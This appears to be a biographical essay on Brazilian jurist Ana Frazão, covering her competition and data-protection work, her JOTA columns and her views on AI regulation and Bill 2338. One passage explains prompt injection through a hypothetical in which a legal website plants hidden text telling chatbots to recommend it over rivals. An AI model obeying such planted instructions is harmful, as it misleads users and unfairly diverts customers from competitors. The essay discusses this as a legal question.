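Frazão also comments publicly on competition policy, so she writes about CADE, the competition authority that she once helped to run and before which she now represents companies. She is open about having both roles. *Proteção de dados e inteligência artificial* (2023), an interview with her in the journal of the National Justice Council, which oversees Brazil's courts, introduces her as a lawyer and professor. The biography in her 2026 interview with Silva and colleagues also mentions both jobs, along with her time at CADE.

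Neither description names her clients, so a reader of anything she wrote about competition between banks would have to look elsewhere to learn that her firm had acted for Santander. This omission is a limit of short biographies, not evidence that a client has influenced her views. While running the firm, Frazão supervised a dissertation in which Penereiro argued for a stricter CADE, which large companies under investigation would be unlikely to want.

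## Books and JOTA column on competition, data and AI, 2017 to 2026

Frazão's books since 2017 cover first competition law, then personal data, from about the time Congress passed the LGPD, and later software that makes decisions about people. She has written about the same subjects for a wider audience in her JOTA column, where by September 2026 she was calling for a slowdown in AI.

### Books she wrote and books she edited

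Frazão published *Direito da Concorrência: pressupostos e perspectivas* with Saraiva in 2017, two years after leaving CADE. The book treats competition law as part of the constitution's economic order, so efficiency is only one of the law's aims. Many competition lawyers and economists take a narrower view, associated with the University of Chicago, in which a merger is a problem mainly if consumers pay more or get less. Frazão's approach lets an authority consider more kinds of harm, but it is harder to apply, because economists can estimate a price rise more easily than they can measure private power. Her votes at CADE were fairly conventional. In the Kroton case, for example, she relied on market shares, barriers to entry and claimed savings, as a commissioner with the narrower view might have done.

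Her other main book from these years is a textbook, *Curso de Proteção de Dados Pessoais: fundamentos da LGPD* (Forense, 2022), written with Angelo Prata de Carvalho and Giovanna Milanez. Under the LGPD, a company needs a legal basis to use someone's personal data, such as the person's consent or the company's "legitimate interest". The law also gives people rights to see, correct and sometimes delete the data. Terms like "legitimate interest" leave a lot to interpretation, so lawyers must argue from the statute's principles as well as its detailed rules.

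She edited three other important volumes with colleagues. The first, in 2018, was a collection on compliance programmes, the internal systems companies use to prevent and detect lawbreaking. She edited it with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge who later chaired the Senate's AI commission. In 2019 she edited a volume on the LGPD with Gustavo Tepedino and Milena Donato Oliva. Most of the statute took effect only in September 2020, so the book interpreted it before courts had applied it.

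The third, also from 2019, was *Inteligência Artificial e Direito: ética, regulação e responsabilidade*, which she edited with Caitlin Mulholland. It came out the year before a deputy introduced Bill 21 of 2020, one of the AI bills that the Senate's commission set out to replace. Frazão was therefore working on AI regulation well before she joined the commission. The edited books are weaker evidence of her own views than the two she wrote, because each contributor is responsible for their own chapter.

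### The column and the idea of a free market

The column shares its name, "Constituição, Empresa e Mercado", with her research group, GECEM, and the group's 2017 e-book. She was already writing it in 2018, when she used it for a series on what the new LGPD would mean for businesses. Her columns of 17 September and 12 November 2026 both appeared on a Thursday, so the column may run weekly, though two dates are too few to tell.

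JOTA (2026) listed a third piece, "Livres mercados e a captura do direito" ("Free markets and the capture of law"), among its new articles on 20 August. The list gives no author, but the article is filed under Frazão's column, so she probably wrote it. She had earlier written the opening chapter of a collection on Brazil's 2019 economic freedom law, about the economic and legal conditions for a truly free market. Her attention to legal conditions suggests that she may think a free market needs rules, for instance against a dominant company that shuts out its rivals, whereas supporters of deregulation often treat a market as free when the state stays out of it.

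She is also interested in how economic ideas get into the law. Her undated article *Existe um mercado de ideias?* discusses a study by the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu of the law and economics movement, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions. They looked at American federal judges who had attended a two-week economics course. Afterwards, the judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favoured laxer enforcement in competition cases.

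Her title plays on the metaphor of a marketplace in which good ideas beat bad ones. The study casts some doubt on that metaphor because it suggests that whoever organises a course for judges can influence the law without winning the argument in public. But it doesn't show that the judges' later rulings were worse. A supporter of the movement could reply that the judges had learned some economics and were making fewer mistakes.

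Frazão has made a related criticism, that important government decisions follow a dominant economic theory "neither thought up by women nor meant for them". *Por um direito econômico com mulheres, para mulheres e além delas* (2023), a JOTA piece by other writers, quotes this view and examines who takes part in Brazil's major economic decisions and who benefits from them.

### Competing for a chatbot's answer

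In her November 2026 column, *Concorrência desleal via inteligência artificial?*, Frazão (2026) applies competition questions to AI by examining a dispute between Escavador and Jusbrasil, two Brazilian websites for searching court records. In the subtitle, she calls it a dispute over "the machines' answer".

One of the column's listed topics is prompt injection, which means putting text where an AI model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. As a hypothetical example, a legal website could include hidden text instructing chatbots to recommend the site over its rivals. The chatbot's user would see only the recommendation. As more people ask chatbots instead of looking through search results, these recommendations become more valuable, which increases the incentive to manipulate them.

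Unfair competition is a different area of law from most of CADE's work. A claim is about how one business treats another, so neither company needs to have market power. Brazil's 1996 industrial property law prohibits using fraudulent means to divert a rival's customers. Deciding what counts as fraudulent is hard because companies may lawfully write their pages so that search engines and chatbots find them easily. A hidden instruction looks worse than ordinary optimisation, since it works only if the user doesn't know about it.

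### Her position on AI in 2024

Frazão set out her views on AI more fully at an event on 23 October 2024 at CEUB, a private university in Brasília, before the Senate passed Bill 2338. The university's law journal published the conversation in 2026 as *Entrevista com a Professora Ana Frazão sobre o uso da inteligência artificial*.

She is most concerned about systems that judge people. Companies use them to help decide who gets a job or a place on a course, what interest rate a borrower pays, and what terms someone is offered for health insurance. She thinks these judgments are very subjective, even though a computer makes them. They threaten equality because a system that learns from past data can treat a common prejudice as a pattern and repeat it. They also threaten due process because people can't contest a judgment they don't understand. She concludes that constitutional law has to protect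 people from digital platforms as well as from the state. This extends her older argument about the social function of the company.

She also described a "new kind of outsourcing" inside companies. Firms now delegate hiring, promotion and dismissal to software, which sometimes both makes the decision and carries it out. They also delegate investment policy and even pricing, which lawyers had long considered the core of free enterprise. She didn't say who should be held responsible for a bad decision. But in her view directors must be properly informed before deciding, and it would be odd if delegating the decision to software removed that duty.

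She worried that large court cases could be decided by who has the better technology instead of who has the better legal claim. Some law firms might study the courts' systems and try to get around them. Prompt injection, which she addressed two years later, is one way to do that. She has also written an article on AI in the judiciary, which the São Paulo state court listed in a March 2025 bulletin (TJSP, 2025).

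Asked whether algorithms should replace fallible human judges, she answered that AI systems also made gross mistakes and invented things, because they work from probability and not truth. She added that only humans reason about causes and about what would have happened if something had been different. These remarks describe the AI of October 2024 at best, and systems have improved so much since then that the second claim is no longer a safe basis for policy. Her argument about due process doesn't depend on that claim, because someone refused a loan by a very accurate system still has an interest in knowing why and in being able to object.

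### Regulating before the evidence is complete

Frazão wants rules that vary with the risk, because AI takes many forms. She accepts that some uses should be banned, and cites autonomous weapons and the digital manipulation of vulnerable groups as examples from Bill 2338. In her view, scientists alone can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that also depends on what a society is willing to accept at a given time, so regulators have to consult the public.

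At the Senate hearing she chaired in 2022, she had presented the precautionary principle as disputed. In the interview she defended it against the common objection that governments shouldn't regulate without consistent scientific evidence, replying that in such a fast-moving field a government that waits for consensus will never act. This is a good answer to someone who demands certainty, but it is less helpful to a legislator who has to choose between two uncertain harms, such as the errors of a new medical system and the illnesses it would have caught. She didn't say how much evidence is enough, although grading rules by risk at least limits the harm from mistakes.

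She argued that existing Brazilian law already applies to AI, even before Congress passes a law specifically on it. She said the LGPD would already have prevented many improper uses if companies were complying with it, and that the consumer code also covers some situations. She didn't cite particular provisions, but an obvious example is article 20 of the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, including decisions about their credit, and ask what criteria the company used. However, a 2019 amendment removed the requirement that a human carry out the review, so companies can automate that too.

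Frazão also had doubts about how much the law can achieve. Ethics codes and protocols do not clearly change the market without legal force, she said, but some people doubt that even legal force is enough, and the LGPD gives them a reason. Unlawful practices continue, and regulators and the higher courts don't respond properly when someone brings a case. She still thought a statute would be a starting point, because it makes rights and responsibilities clear and gives citizens something to rely on. (The English translation, Frazão's *Interview with Professor Ana Frazão on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reverses part of this. It has her saying that without legal force there are "now" clear changes in the market, where the Portuguese has "no" clear changes.)

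Her example of the LGPD is more convincing than the solution she proposes. If authorities don't enforce the clear rights people already have, giving people more rights won't solve the problem. Under the version of Bill 2338 that the Senate passed, the data protection authority would also coordinate AI regulation, so the bill's success would depend partly on the body responsible for enforcing the LGPD.

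### The call for a slowdown

In the 2024 interview, Frazão argued that regulation was compatible with innovation and was "the only way" to combine AI's benefits with fundamental rights. Her column of 17 September 2026, *A urgente necessidade de desaceleração dos avanços da IA* (Frazão, 2026), goes further and calls a slowdown in AI's advances an urgent need. Risk-based rules can restrict only particular uses without changing the overall pace of development. A slowdown also affects useful applications, so it needs a stronger justification.

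The basis of her argument had also changed. In the interview she said governments shouldn't have to wait for a consensus, but in the column's subtitle she pointed to a "recent and unexpected consensus" on containing serious risks already mapped. If there is such a consensus, she has less need of the precautionary principle.

*O paradoxo de desacelerar a inteligência artificial* (2026), an opinion article published in O Tempo twelve days later, was more skeptical of the calls to slow down, arguing that executives were making them for political rather than technical reasons. If Frazão's consensus includes those executives, their motive weakens it, because people who agree out of self-interest provide little evidence about the risks. A company that is already ahead might welcome limits that keep its rivals behind. Frazão had seen something similar at CADE with the rules on distance learning.

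But a warning can be true even if the motive behind it is bad, so the objection gives no reason to think the risks are small. The objection is strongest against a slowdown designed by the leading companies, and weaker against one that public authorities design and apply to those companies first.

Xavier (2026), in *Política de IA não pode se limitar à regulação*, published in JOTA in October, disagrees with Frazão's emphasis more than her conclusion. He argues that governments must combine the protection of rights with infrastructure, data, training and technological capacity, while Frazão's interview was almost entirely about protection. A country can restrict harmful uses of AI and still depend on foreign companies for the technology, and Bill 2338 could only partly reduce the economic power this gives them.

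Some of the bill's defenders see regulation as one way to reduce that dependence. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) described regulating and developing AI as an urgent exercise of sovereignty, and warned that the technology could deepen Brazil's inequalities and its reliance on others. Mendes had been the Senate commission's rapporteur.

### Where Bill 2338 stands

The bill has moved slowly since it reached the Chamber of Deputies. The special committee was still holding hearings on 16 September 2025, according to *Informação Técnica*, a summary by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026).

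Motta also wanted talks with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This is because a bill that began in the Senate goes back there if the deputies amend it, and the senators can reject the changes.

The bill's content was also still under discussion. At a debate in August, specialists and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). On 25 August, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur, which suggests that the Chamber had not finished with the bill more than 20 months after the Senate passed it.
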